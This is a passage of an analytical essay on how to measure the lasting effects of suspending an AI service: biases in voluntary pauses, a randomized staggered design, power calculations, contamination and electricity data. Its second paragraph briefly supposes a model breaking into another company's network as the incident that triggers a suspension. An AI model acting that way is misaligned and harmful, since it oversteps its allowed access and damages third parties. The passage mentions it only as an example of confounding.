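Governments and companies choose when to suspend a system, and their reasons often also affect later use. One example is an outage that follows a surge in demand. Three other cases could bias the estimates in different directions.

An incident may cause both the suspension and a loss of trust. If customers leave because a model broke into another company's network, a before-and-after comparison will count their departure as an effect of the suspension, even though they would have left anyway. Comparing the company with one that had a similar incident and kept its service running would avoid this error, but few such pairs exist.

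A company that chooses when to pause will tend to pick a time when pausing does little harm to its business, such as a gap between training runs or a quiet season for customers. Estimates from voluntary pauses therefore likely understate the effects of a suspension that a regulator imposes at a bad time.

The cases that researchers can study also leave out the worst outcomes. OpenAI shut Sora down permanently, so Sora does not appear in any comparison of use before and after a pause. Owners bring a service back when they can fix the problem and still expect customers to want it. A sample of completed suspensions therefore makes recovery look more common than it would be if a regulator suspended services at random.

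### A study that could answer the question

A better study would begin with a provider that has to interrupt its service anyway, for example to install a new safeguard. The provider could interrupt groups of customers in a random order rather than all at once, and compare them with those still waiting. The random order would remove the bias that comes from choosing the date. Randomly varying the length of the suspension, and telling only some groups when service will return, would separate the effect of its length from the effect of people's expectations.

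A study with more groups can detect a smaller effect. Suppose 80 regions take part, half lose access, and use in each region varies by 10% from week to week, with half of each deviation carrying over to the next week. With eight weeks of data on each side of the suspension, the minimum detectable effect is about 5%. Use varies far more between individual customers than between regions, but a study can include many more customers. If each customer's use varied by 100%, a study of Ramp's 85,000 businesses could detect a change of about 1.5% in the average customer's use.

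Total demand would be much harder to estimate precisely because, according to Econ Lab, 1% of firms account for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. On the same assumptions, a sample of the 850 largest firms could be used to detect only a change of about 15% or more. The provider should therefore pair large customers with similar use before the interruption, then choose at random which one in each pair loses access first.

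*Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), a simulation study, concludes that researchers can recover the precision lost to carry-over by modelling it, but not the precision lost when participants drop out or when groups start at different times and respond differently. A study of suspensions needs to plan for those last two losses. Dropout matters especially because a customer who leaves for a rival is part of the lasting effect, so the study has to count that customer's use of the provider as zero instead of removing the customer from the data. *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* (2021) gives formulas for choosing the number of groups when their starting dates differ.

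The suspended and comparison groups must also stay separate. Whole companies should lose access together, because colleagues share accounts and software, and the block should apply to accounts instead of locations, so that users can't get around it with a VPN. If chips are scarce, the provider would have to keep those freed by the suspension from serving the comparison groups. Otherwise the comparison groups would use AI more, and the estimated loss would be too large.

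Researchers should publish their forecast of each group's use, with a margin of error, before the suspension begins. They could check that margin by making the same forecast for earlier dates when there was no suspension. If those forecasts were usually wrong by 8%, a gap of 5% after the suspension would be weak evidence of a lasting effect. Nobody can register a forecast in time for an emergency order, but an independent group could publish one every month for the main providers.

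The study needs data on customers' total use of AI as well as their use of the suspended service, because only the total can show whether they used less AI or moved to other services. A price experiment suggests what such records can show. OpenAI discounted two of its models for 19 days in the summer of 2026, and use of one rose 13.8-fold. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that nearly a third of the people who tried a discounted model stayed with it. A company's totals can't show this, nor can they show how many of those people would have adopted the model at full price. A comparison group that never saw the discount would have shown the latter.

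Follow-up should last at least six months to cover the snapback, the first contract renewals and the return of customers who had only been trying a rival. *Natural Experiments*, a review of methods in public-health research, describes how to treat the period in which an effect is still developing as a separate segment. Doing so here would keep a burst of deferred work from being mistaken for a recovery. Six months of data would measure a change in level more precisely than a change in growth. With a single series, 26 weeks of data on each side of the suspension and 5% weekly variation, the suspension would have to cut annual growth from a factor of 3 to about 2.3 for the change to be reliably detectable.

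Electricity use would have to be measured separately, with hourly readings from the buildings that run the suspended model, including the output of any on-site generators. Those readings would show within a day whether the chips went idle or took on other work. The operators already have them. The EIA could collect them under the confidentiality rules that cover its planned survey, but it would have to ask for hourly figures instead of one annual total.
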